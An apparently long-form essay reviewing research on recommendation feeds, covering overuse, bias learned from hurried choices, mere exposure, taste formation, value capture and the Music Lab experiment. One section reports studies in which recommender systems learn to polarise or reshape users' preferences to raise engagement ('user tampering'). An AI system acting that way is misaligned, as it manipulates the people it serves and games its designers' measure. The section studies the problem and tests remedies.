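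The estimate of 31% may be too low for today's feeds, because the experiment took place in 2020, before short videos had spread to most platforms, and because the model ignores the possibility that one person's overuse draws in her friends. But it could instead be too high, because the surveys walked participants through setting limits to match their ideal screen time, and fewer would probably have set limits without that help. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, so the experiment is weak evidence about children.

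A bigger gap in the argument about feeds is that the experiment didn't change how anyone's feed was ranked. People also overuse web browsers, which don't rank anything, and they might overuse a chronological feed nearly as much. The experiment shows that people's use of these apps often exceeds what they would choose in advance. Whether ranking by engagement makes this worse depends on what ranking systems learn from impulsive behaviour.

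### What an algorithm learns from hurried choices

A recommender system predicts clicks, though its designers hope to identify preferences. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) compare this to training software on radiologists' snap diagnoses in the hope of capturing their considered ones. If quick decisions contain more errors than slow ones, a system trained on quick decisions should reproduce more errors.

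Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this using prejudice, which tends to show more in snap decisions. They asked 981 people to choose four films from 42, each recommended by a stranger with a randomly assigned name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes, a warning that this wasn't long, and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 753 white men.

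The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same people. The table shows the advantage a film had when its recommender seemed to belong to the participant's own group.

| | People, unhurried | People, hurried | Algorithm, unhurried data | Algorithm, hurried data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
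| Second experiment | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

Points are percentage points in the chance of choosing a film, and places are positions in the ranking. In the first experiment, as the researchers expected, hurried choices showed more favouritism, and the algorithm that learned from them showed even more.

The second is harder to interpret. The men's favouritism was statistically indistinguishable from zero whether or not they were hurried, and hurry didn't increase it, yet the algorithm trained on hurried choices was again the more biased one. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many choices, so it can pick up a bias too faint to detect in the raw data, and that ranking items magnifies small differences. This could explain why both algorithms showed bias, but not why the one trained on hurried choices showed more, since the men showed,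 if anything, slightly less favouritism when hurried.

The researchers also studied Facebook itself by having 662 American users share their screens and rate posts from people among the first 60 items in their feeds, from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Among posts that users wanted to see equally, the feed placed those by people of the user's own race about 1.2 positions higher. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.1 positions. They detected no such bias in People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. Users said they thought more carefully about adding friends than about reacting to posts.

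For some of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each user had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the ten users had interacted with. The feed fell between what users said they wanted and what they did, as one would expect if it had learned from behaviour they wouldn't fully endorse.

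The comparison with People You May Know is weaker than it looks, because the two lists differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them. Agan and colleagues also asked users how familiar each suggested friend was, which isn't the same as asking whether they wanted to add that person. Some users may not have been frank about race, though they didn't know the study was about it. For convenience, Agan and colleagues treat slow decisions as people's preferences, but they acknowledge that nobody can definitively know someone's "true" preferences.

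They suggest that platforms find out how much thought goes into each kind of behaviour, and correct the ranking where quick and slow behaviour diverge. Commenting on a video, for instance, takes more deliberation than letting it play. But slower behaviour doesn't always reflect considered judgement. The quarrel in the car park outranked the explainer largely because it drew comments and shares, and people can put a good deal of effort into a furious reply and regret it by the evening.

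### Why moral and emotional posts hold attention

Angry posts spread for reasons that predate social media. In *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel (2020) explain the spread of moral and emotional content through motivation, attention and design (MAD). People are motivated to share such content because it supports their group and improves their standing within it. It also catches their attention. Platform design amplifies both tendencies, for example by giving users immediate, countable approval.

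People scrolling through a feed may give each post a fraction of a second, so a post has to catch the eye before its quality can matter. Human perception prioritises things that bear on a person's goals. News that someone has cheated or may be dangerous is useful to anyone who lives among other people, and emotional signals often call for a quick response. The brain registers a word's emotional significance within about a quarter of a second, well before the reader could judge the post's quality.

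Brady and colleagues cite a laboratory test of this idea. When words appear in rapid succession, people who have just spotted one target word tend to miss another that follows closely. Participants noticed the second target more often when it was a moral or emotional word than when it was neutral. Political tweets containing the words that participants noticed most often also tended to be shared more.

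In an earlier study of more than 500,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, tweets were shared roughly 20% more for each additional word that was both moral and emotional. These words weren't always angry. After the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2015, positive emotion spread furthest among messages supporting the decision.

Such correlations could arise because people use stronger language about events that would have spread anyway. But Brady and Van Bavel have since run five preregistered experiments with 2,498 participants, and found that including moral-emotional language in a political message makes people say they are more willing to share it.

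A system that ranks by predicted shares will therefore tend to favour posts in this style, whether or not they are well argued. That fits the claim that feeds reward something other than quality. It is weaker support for the claim that feeds work against people's considered judgement, because people often share moral content on purpose, to defend a cause or group they care about. Someone who stops at an angry post about an unlawful eviction may be glad afterwards that she saw it. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to ask users about the posts that ranking selects, as a later audit of Twitter did.

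## The view that repeated exposure remakes taste

Some critics suspect that someone who watches enough videos of car-park quarrels will start to enjoy them, and may end up thinking them good. Critics who blame impulse assume instead that users' standards stay the same after an evening of watching such videos. Emanuele Arielli, in *Taste and the algorithm*, compares recommenders to a telescope that at first helps a person see but is later turned on that person, who is then observed and transformed.

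If these critics are right, a pause between videos or a daily time limit won't bring back anyone's old preferences. A user's satisfaction also becomes weaker evidence in favour of the feed, because the feed may have changed what satisfies her.

### How familiarity changes liking

People tend to like a thing more after encountering it repeatedly, even if they gain nothing else from the encounters. The psychologist Robert Zajonc described this mere-exposure effect in 1968. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a story from the same year, in which someone completely covered by a black bag attended a course at Oregon State University. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly.

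A later review covered about 200 studies of the effect, many of which used stimuli that meant nothing to the participants, such as Japanese characters they couldn't read. In an experiment more like a feed, people saw pictures of invented products in various proportions. Each extra exposure raised their ratings of the proportions' attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points.

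Liking rises with exposure only up to a point. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in 1970 that people most enjoy things that are moderately novel, so a graph of enjoyment against familiarity is an upside-down U. People can tire of things quickly. Curmei and colleagues cite one experiment in which listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it.

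In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy used the term "consumption capital" for the past experience that lets a person get more out of a good. Someone who has heard thirty operas, for example, will probably enjoy the next one more than a newcomer would. Consumption capital differs from the habit formation that Allcott and colleagues found in phone use, which didn't necessarily make the apps more enjoyable.

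These accounts have different implications for feeds. Curmei and colleagues write a user's tastes at step *t* as a list of numbers, $\pi_t$, and describe an item by a similar list, $v_t$. Their model of mere exposure is

$$
\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t),
$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance that her taste moves towards each item she sees. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.02 and a user whose interest in sport is 0 sees only items that score 1 for sport. After 50 items her interest is 0.64, and after 200 it is 0.98. But Curmei and colleagues also model hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's happiness to return to a baseline. In that model she goes back to her original level of interest whatever the feed shows her. So a simulation of a feed can predict a large change in taste or none, depending on which psychological effect the modeller builds in.

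### Do bad paintings grow on people?

In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*, the psychologist James Cutting (2003) investigated whether exposure helps keep famous paintings famous. He assembled 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, each pair by the same artist and similar in date, style and subject. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books. He used these counts to estimate how often people would have come across each picture in ordinary life.

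Across the 51 colour pairs, students preferred the more often reproduced picture 57% of the time, although they recognised very few of the pictures. Children aged six to nine showed no such preference. Cutting took this as evidence that adults' preferences came from exposure, which the children lacked. But perhaps publishers reproduce the better paintings, and adults have learned to see what makes them better.

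To separate these explanations, Cutting changed the exposure. During 21 classes of a psychology course, he showed students the paintings for about two seconds each, without comment. The rarer picture in each pair appeared four times and the more common one once. When 116 students chose between the pictures in each pair at the end of the course, they preferred the more common one only 48% of the time. About eight seconds of viewing, spread over a term, had eliminated the more common pictures' advantage. If the students had judged by quality alone, the classroom showings should have made no difference.

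The philosophers Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) then tried the same idea with paintings they considered bad. In *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, they repeatedly showed people works by John Everett Millais, a respected English Pre-Raphaelite, and by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom one critic accused of "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". People liked Kinkade's paintings less after exposure, but not Millais's.

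If that result holds generally, a feed has limited power to make people like bad work. Repetition would help good work that people have overlooked, but they would tire of bad work however often the feed showed it to them. Meskin and colleagues propose repeated viewing as a rough test of whether art is bad.

The two experiments can be reconciled. Cutting deliberately paired similar works by the same painter, so his results show that exposure can influence which of two pictures of roughly comparable merit people prefer, but not that it can make them like a terrible one. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a later reply to critics, he says that he never denied the role of quality, but set it aside because he had no idea how to measure it.

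He also points out that one bad artist can't represent all bad art. People might have tired of Kinkade's glowing cottages because of their style or colours. A better experiment would use at least two good and two bad painters from the same period. Meskin and colleagues considered using Armen Eloyan's pictures as examples of bad art in a planned follow-up, but dropped the pictures because they had grown to like them. This creates another problem, because researchers who exclude pictures they come to like are bound to find that bad art doesn't grow on people.

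In *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, Bence Nanay objects that both experiments measured people's liking for the same pictures they had been shown. Someone who comes to prefer one Sisley landscape hasn't necessarily acquired a taste for Sisley, let alone for Impressionism. To show a change of taste, researchers would have to show people some paintings and then measure their liking for others of the same kind. Nanay suspects that exposure does have this wider effect. For instance, film critics who grew up on Antonioni and Bergman in the 1960s tend to admire newer directors such as Béla Tarr, whose films have similar compositions. Cutting agrees that the experiment would be worth doing, and cites a study in which seeing some Chinese characters slightly increased people's liking for others they hadn't seen.

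The experiments also recorded quick preferences, which can differ from judgements of quality. Nanay mentions that the philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours in front of a painting before judging it. Many people give a video in their feed less time than Cutting's students gave a Monet, so the experiments may describe scrolling quite well. They are a poorer guide to whether careful thought would change people's minds about what is good.

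### Knight's model of tastes that take years to form

Hip-hop grew out of parties like the one in the Bronx in 1973 where DJ Kool Herc looped the percussion breaks from funk records, but it took another two decades to become the top-selling genre in America. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight imagines that a recommendation algorithm had controlled music discovery in 1978. The algorithm plays some early hip-hop to listeners used to disco and funk, and stops recommending the genre when few of them respond. It correctly predicts that these listeners won't like hip-hop yet, but it also takes away their chance to learn to like it.

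Knight, an economist, published a mathematical model of this problem in 2026. In the model, a listener's enjoyment depends on the quality of the music and on how familiar she is with its style. The effect of familiarity follows Berlyne's upside-down U, so moderate exposure builds appreciation and too much makes the music stale. Becker and Murphy's model did not include this decline. A platform chooses what to play and observes engagement, which reflects both quality and familiarity. Low engagement may mean that a song is bad or that the listener hasn't heard enough of its kind.

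The following invented figures show how much a listener enjoys each of two songs, on a scale from 0 to 10, each time she hears it.

| Hearing | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Song A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | **24** |
| Song B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | **27** |

A test that plays each song twice puts A ahead by 12 to 5. Playing each song four times still puts A ahead, by 21 to 18, though B is worth more over five plays. With time for seven plays in total, the listener would do best to hear A twice and B five times.

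Knight finds two ways a platform can go wrong. The first is short-sightedness. Suppose a platform had the exact figures in both rows of the table but always chose the song the listener would enjoy more on the next play. It would play A five times in a row, because she would enjoy even the fifth hearing of A more than the first hearing of B. Real platforms typically test changes for weeks or months, but people may take years to appreciate a genre.

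The second is to mistake the effects of past recommendations for fixed facts about the music. Suppose constant play leaves A stuck at 3, while the platform plays B so rarely that the listener forgets it between hearings and B never rises above 2. The platform estimates that A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, so it keeps playing A. Its predictions are accurate, and new data will keep confirming them as long as it behaves the same way. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. The platform never gets data showing that a rest would make A enjoyable again, or that a run of plays would take B to 9.

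Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that the rate at which such a platform tries new things eventually falls to zero. Knight checked his proofs with 1,000 simulated trials and found that listeners did better when the platform's predictions contained moderate error. In the example, a platform that overrated B by mistake might play it five times in a row, which would give the listener a break from A and let her reach the hearings she enjoys most. Too much error is harmful because the platform then plays a lot of music she will never like. Knight would prefer platforms to explore unfamiliar work on purpose and track how much of each style they have already played to each listener.

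Hip-hop is a less convincing example than it seems, because the people at the Bronx parties danced to it without needing years of exposure. A personalised recommender could have found them, and then others like them, without waiting for disco fans to start liking hip-hop. Human gatekeepers were also slow to accept it. Black radio stations avoided hip-hop for years even after "Rapper's Delight" became a hit in 1979. Knight's argument applies to human curators too, so it doesn't show that listeners were better off before algorithms.

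Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, also treat musical taste as learned from each encounter. In their simulations, algorithmic curation has little effect on the diversity of listening up to a threshold, then reduces it sharply. Listeners with more cultural capital, roughly a richer background in the arts, resist the change better. They conclude that economists can't rely on revealed preference to evaluate a cultural market, because people adapt to a poor market and then choose what it offers. Their argument is a serious problem for anyone who defends feeds by pointing to what users choose, but it applies equally to radio and record shops, and it doesn't show that any particular market is poor.

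### Why a system might score better by changing its users

In Knight's model, the platform changes people's tastes by accident. But training may also favour systems that make users easier to please.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender that its designers assess by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score better by improving its predictions, or by making its users' clicks easier to predict, either by changing existing users' interests or by driving unpredictable users away. The designers wanted better predictions, but the score rewards all three methods equally.

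Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the system wouldn't learn that behaviour however long it trained. A system that learns only from the next click can't connect today's recommendation with a change in the user next month, so the incentive to change the user normally stays hidden.

A seemingly harmless change to training can reveal an incentive to make users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, in which many copies of a system learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. A copy that has made its users more predictable will tend to score well and survive, even though nobody has told any copy to plan ahead. Companies do something similar when they run several versions of a feed for a month and keep the one with the highest engagement.

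In a test of this on a simulated news site, showing a user an article always increased her interest in its topic, and users' likelihood of returning depended on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift appeared only in systems with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't exploit the opportunity.

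Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that moves each copy between separate groups of users, so that it can't benefit from users it has changed. This worked in simpler tests but failed on the news site. They stress that they built the drift in interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can increase such drift, but not whether real readers' interests drift in this way.

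Reinforcement learning can make the incentive more direct. It trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a long series of actions, so the system can learn to make a recommendation that gets few clicks now if it leads to more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, report that Facebook and other major platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning.

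Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system has identical records of both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. An accurate causal model of recommendation must therefore include users' hidden interests. These interests affect what users click on, and what they read may in turn affect their interests, so the system could increase its reward by changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for cases where a system learns to manipulate people's preferences or opinions to increase later engagement.

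In one simulation of a site for political content, a standard reinforcement-learning method consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, then got clicks more reliably by showing them content that matched their new views. The system only had to learn that one sequence of recommendations led to more clicks than another, which required no concept of polarisation.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much such a strategy might gain. They simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, all starting near the same point. Users' choices were less random at two other points on the circle, so a recommender could earn more engagement from them there. The users' preferences also shifted gradually to suit the content they expected to receive.

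The researchers compared a system that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement. They valued the items users chose according to three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run, with penalty |
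|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the things users chose had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction but less far, so avoiding long-run planning reduces the problem without removing it. The last column shows the long-run system when trained to do well on all three measures at once. This training cut its engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to their original preferences.

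A real company can't directly observe its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues propose estimating them with a model trained on records of what users had seen and chosen. They used the model to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender before its launch. In their tests, the estimates were sometimes quite inaccurate, but they still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one.

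The penalty depends on what counts as a safe change. Someone who comes to love jazz has moved away from her original preferences, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody wants a system that keeps people's tastes fixed. They use the random feed to represent how preferences would develop "naturally", but someone who watches random videos for a year is unlikely to develop the same tastes as she would without a feed. Measures like these can help identify large changes to investigate, but they can't show whether those changes are for the worse.

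In all three studies, the researchers chose how simulated people respond to what they see, and Carroll and colleagues say they designed their setting so that a long-run system would act on the incentive. The simulations therefore show that ordinary training methods can find and use a way of changing people if one exists, but they give no evidence of how easily real people change.

Real users may also resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model someone who clicks less often whenever she finds her opinions have moved too far from where they started. She drifts less than a passive user, and if the recommendations stay far enough from her original views, her chance of clicking falls towards zero. But the model assumes that she remembers her old views and wants to keep them. Someone whose taste in comedy has changed over three years may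 think her taste has improved and see no reason to resist.

### Tests on working platforms

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Several later experiments with real users are relevant to parts of the argument, but they mostly recorded what people clicked on or watched.

*Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) gives some support to the idea that familiarity attracts people. Its participants were consistently more likely to click on articles that overlapped with what they had already seen than on novel ones. But they were more likely to engage with novel articles when an algorithm curated them than when they saw social cues, so a feed based on people's friends wouldn't necessarily broaden their interests more than an algorithm does.

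In the Netflix experiment reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, improved recommendations moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that better prediction pushes everyone towards the same few hits. It doesn't refute Knight, because each subscriber's range can narrow while viewing overall spreads across more titles. For example, one subscriber may be shown only Nordic crime dramas and another only baking contests.

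*When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) comes closer to testing Knight's advice. The researchers used people's viewing histories to estimate how curious a recommendation would make each of them, and built a recommender around this measure. In an online experiment on a video-streaming platform, the recommender outperformed the platform's latest system, which suggests that the platform had been too cautious about what it showed people. However, the short-sighted platform Knight describes neglects unfamiliar work because that work does badly in short tests, whereas here the more adventurous recommendations did better in the test. The viewers may already have been inclined to like what they found.

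The slow changes in Knight's model are much harder to test. Dolan notes that a platform would have to run an experiment for years to follow people as they learn to like a style and then tire of it, which few technology companies would find practical. Dolan suggests using old streaming records instead to see whether listeners tired of genres more quickly after targeted recommendations arrived.

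## The view that scores and popularity counts replace people's own standards

Feeds show numbers alongside posts, such as the like count on a video or a film's percentage score or star rating. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, thinks people can stop judging things by their own standards and go by these numbers instead. This would be a more direct effect than the one described by critics of repeated exposure, who think tastes shift as people get used to what they see.

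This could happen to people who post and to people who watch. A comedian who once wanted to make her friends laugh may come to want likes, and a viewer who once looked for films that moved her may come to look for high ratings. Nguyen's examples mostly involve people trying to raise their own scores, whereas most of the experiments are about audiences.

### How a number takes over

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with John and Shelley, two friends of a relative of Nguyen's, who took their Fitbits on a European holiday. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but only steps came with a clear score.

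He calls this value capture and gives three conditions for it. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Second, she encounters an explicit version of those values in her surroundings, usually simplified and often numerical. Third, she adopts that version without adapting it, and it comes to dominate her decisions in the part of her life it covers.

The third condition excludes many ordinary uses of numbers. Someone who counts steps for a few months, then asks whether she feels any better and changes her step goal if she doesn't, is still judging the number by her own standards. A student who wants to reform immigration law may prefer a highly ranked law school because it will give her influence, but accept a lower-ranked one that teaches activism well. She would be captured if she simply went to the highest-ranked school that would take her.

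Capture can also be hard to detect. In what Nguyen calls application capture, a person describes her values as she always did but uses a metric to decide whether she has lived up to them. An academic may sincerely say throughout her career that she cares about truth, yet judge each of her articles by its citations. Similarly, a film lover could keep saying that she values originality while using a film's score to decide whether it was good, and a survey of her stated preferences would not detect the change.

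Nguyen's favourite evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings in *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants read about each school's mission, visited and talked to people, which made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most relied on the rankings. Schools that kept to an unusual mission, such as serving a poor local community, dropped in the rankings and quickly lost donations and applicants, so schools had to pursue rank whatever they valued. Some students had a practical reason to care about rank, since employers read the rankings, but Espeland and Sauder found that most students seemed to care about it for its own sake.

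Incentives are even less likely to explain how governments responded to the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report explaining how crude the ranking was. Governments largely ignored the report and became intent on moving up the list, although there was no reward for doing so.

### Why the numbers are hard to ignore

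Nguyen's explanation is partly psychological. People tend to believe claims that are easy to take in, even when they are easy for an irrelevant reason, such as a legible font or repetition. Numbers are familiar to everyone, so people may trust a score more than their own vague sense that a school or a song suits them.

Numbers also make people's choices easier to explain. Nguyen took up yo-yoing while researching scoring systems, and according to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a summary of an interview with him, he got odd looks when he mentioned it at dinner parties. It is hard to tell a stranger why a yo-yo trick is beautiful, but anyone would immediately understand wanting to beat a record.

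The third attraction is clarity, which games also offer. Nguyen (2026), in *The Score*, describes ordinary life as a tangle of aims that are hard to compare, such as reading to a child, exercising and answering email. In a game, players know exactly what they want and how well they have done. They can enjoy this clarity safely because they usually drop the goal when the game ends. Follower counts and university rankings offer the same clarity, but about things that continue to matter.

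Nguyen joined Twitter to talk to people and learn from them. After a few of his posts spread widely, he began to search his thoughts for anything "peppy and sharp and quick enough to blow up", and cared less about whether it was true or deep.

Nguyen's *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* gives three reasons to doubt that a like count fairly summarises many people's values, even though each user presses the button for her own reasons. Users mostly press Like when they first read a post, so the count misses ideas they come to appreciate later. It also gives the same weight to a post that mildly amused someone as to one that changed her life. And if everyone pursues likes, people who came to Twitter with very different purposes will all be trying to please the same crowd.

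He illustrates the second answer with the philosopher Matt Strohl's criticism of Rotten Tomatoes, a site that reports what percentage of a film's reviews are positive. Suppose ten critics each give two films a mark out of 10, and the site counts a mark of 6 or more as positive.

| | Marks | Positive reviews | Average mark |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Film A | Ten critics give 6 | 100% | 6 |
| Film B | Five give 10, five give 4 | 50% | 7 |

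Film A's percentage makes it look excellent, though no critic thought it more than decent, while half the critics thought film B was perfect. A viewer who knows how the site works can still use the percentage to judge how likely a film is to disappoint her. If she takes it as a measure of how good films are, she will learn to prefer inoffensive ones.

Companies can adopt a poor measure too. Some years before ChatGPT, Nguyen met computer scientists who were trying to build an AI that made good art. One team judged the AI's output by how closely it resembled the Netflix shows with the most hours watched. Nguyen objected that they were training it to make addictive shows. They answered that this was the dataset they had, and that they would gladly use a better dataset for good art if he could show them one.

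### Why a chosen score can still be a loss

People often buy step counters because they want a push to walk more, so it may seem patronising to call the result a harm. Nguyen accepts that value capture can be voluntary. An early version of his paper argued that it violated autonomy, but he dropped the argument because he couldn't reconcile it with how much even very independent people get their values from others.

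Nguyen now argues that captured values tend to fit people badly. He relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people discover which goals suit them by trying them out. On this view, interest and delight are evidence that a goal suits someone, while boredom and dread are evidence against it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of completing ever harder climbs, as rated on an agreed scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He switched to climbing moderately hard routes as gracefully as he could, and began coming home happy.

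Someone who has adopted a platform's score can't adjust it; she can only accept it as it is or give it up. She may notice that chasing likes depresses her, but she can't make Twitter count only the readers who changed their minds.

Nguyen thinks this rigidity is unavoidable, and takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. This made it a useful measure of what land was worth to people, but only locals could work out how big a hide should be. A distant office needs a unit that is the same everywhere, such as the acre. Likes resemble acres in that a computer can collect and add them without any information about the people involved.

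If this is right, designing better scores won't solve the problem, because the same features that make a measure useful to a large organisation make it unsuitable as a personal ideal. Nguyen thinks this drawback is worth accepting when millions of people have to aim at one target, as with carbon emissions or vaccination. He finds it much harder to see what people gain from sharing a single standard in music.

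The argument is persuasive about people who already have good standards of their own or could develop them, but beginners may have none. Nguyen says in *The Score* that he would never have noticed the pleasure of moving well if the grading system hadn't first made him try difficult climbs. Similarly, a newcomer to jazz could reasonably start with the ten most admired albums, provided that she later trusts her own judgement over the list.

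Without public numbers, people may also depend on the private judgement of someone powerful. For example, a visible count of plays might have embarrassed the radio stations that were slow to accept hip-hop. 99% Invisible reports Nguyen's example of New York policing, where clear figures for arrests and solved cases at first exposed corruption and bias, but officers later learned to improve them by discouraging people from reporting crimes.

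Browning and Adams (2023), in *Why Twitter does not gamify communication*, reject Nguyen's description of Twitter altogether. But Nguyen claims only that Twitter's design invites people to adopt its scores as their goals, and that they can decline. Experiments are needed to find out how many people adopt them.

### Ridge's case for value capture

The philosopher Michael Ridge, in *The Value of Value Capture* (2021), thinks that adopting a crude value can sometimes be exactly what a person needs. He is responding to an earlier book by Nguyen, which allowed that scores do little harm when the goal is simple to begin with, as in learning a language. Ridge argues that scores can also help when the right values are complicated, because the scores replace those values.

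He distinguishes values that are wrong because they are false from values that are wrong because a person who holds them will live worse. The two usually go together, but not always. For example, an occasional glass of wine might be ideal for a woman who nonetheless has a high risk of alcoholism. The belief that she should never drink is then false, but she may still be better off holding it. Without that belief, she could truthfully tell herself on any given evening that one glass will almost certainly do no harm.

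Ridge compares her to a group of people in a prisoner's dilemma, with a different self choosing each evening whether to drink. Suppose a drink gives her 1 unit of pleasure tonight but, by raising her risk of alcoholism, does her an average of 0.02 units of harm on each of the next 100 evenings. If she thinks only about tonight, drinking always looks better. But if she drinks every night, each evening will eventually bring 1 unit of pleasure and 100 × 0.02 = 2 units of harm from earlier drinks.

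Nomo, an app for people giving up alcohol, counts how long a user has stayed sober, down to the minute, and awards a chip at each milestone. Ridge suggests that the count may strengthen the belief that a single drink would be a disaster.

Ridge's argument shows that a simple rule can protect people from a series of individually tempting choices, but the rule may not have to be false. In the worked example, each drink does 2 units of harm and only 1 of good, so a woman who counted all the later evenings could truly say that tonight's drink wasn't worth it. Her difficulty would be acting on that belief. She needs a false belief only if an occasional drink is worth having and she can't trust herself to stop there. Ridge describes his drinker this way, and there are surely such people, but he acknowledges that absolute beliefs can backfire. Some people who think that one drink means ruin will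 start binge drinking after a single lapse.

Nguyen could also deny that this is value capture. A woman who chooses the rule because she knows her own history, and would reconsider it on medical advice, still controls it, even though she refuses to reopen the question every evening. In any case, he says capture involves a trade-off and isn't always wrong, so the two philosophers disagree less than their titles suggest.

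Ridge's point applies to phones. A limit of thirty minutes a day on Instagram is a crude measure, because it counts time spent on a friend's wedding photographs and on a stranger's quarrel equally. 99% Invisible mentions that Nguyen's screen time once soared because he was reading two translations of Kant on his iPad. Yet most people chose to use such limits when Allcott and colleagues offered them, presumably because judging each video on its merits hadn't worked.

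This defence is hard to extend to like counts and star ratings as standards of quality. The drinker needs a rigid rule because trusting her judgement on the wrong evening could ruin her life, whereas someone who decides for herself whether a song is good, and gets it wrong, loses only three minutes.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

Researchers can more easily test whether people let numbers override their own judgement by studying audiences than by studying law students, because they can change the numbers that audiences see. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment known as Music Lab. The researchers built a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers.

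Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. They chose what to listen to, rated each song from one to five stars as it played, and could then download it. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which started at zero. The same song's popularity could therefore develop separately in eight groups of very similar listeners.

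The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, they arranged the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second time, they listed the songs in a single column and, in the eight worlds, put the most downloaded song at the top.

In both versions, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than among people who didn't see the counts. The gap was wider in the second version.

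The counts also made success harder to predict. To measure a song's unpredictability, the researchers calculated its share of all downloads in each world, then averaged the differences between every pair of worlds. If a song had 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 points, and its unpredictability would be 6 points. To estimate how much variation chance alone would produce, they repeatedly split the independent group in half and compared the halves. The differences between worlds were larger than those between the halves, especially in the second version.

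Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who couldn't see the download counts. When listeners could see the counts, the best songs by this measure never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The measure is limited because it records what these listeners liked without prompting, not what a good critic would say after a month with the song. But it is enough to show that a hit can owe much of its success to luck. If there had been only one chart, people would probably have attributed the winning song's success to its merit.

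A real platform has only one history. Nguyen observes in *The Score* (quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2026) that almost anyone can publish on the internet, but everyone has to find things through a few algorithms. An early accident in a popular chart can therefore affect a very large audience.

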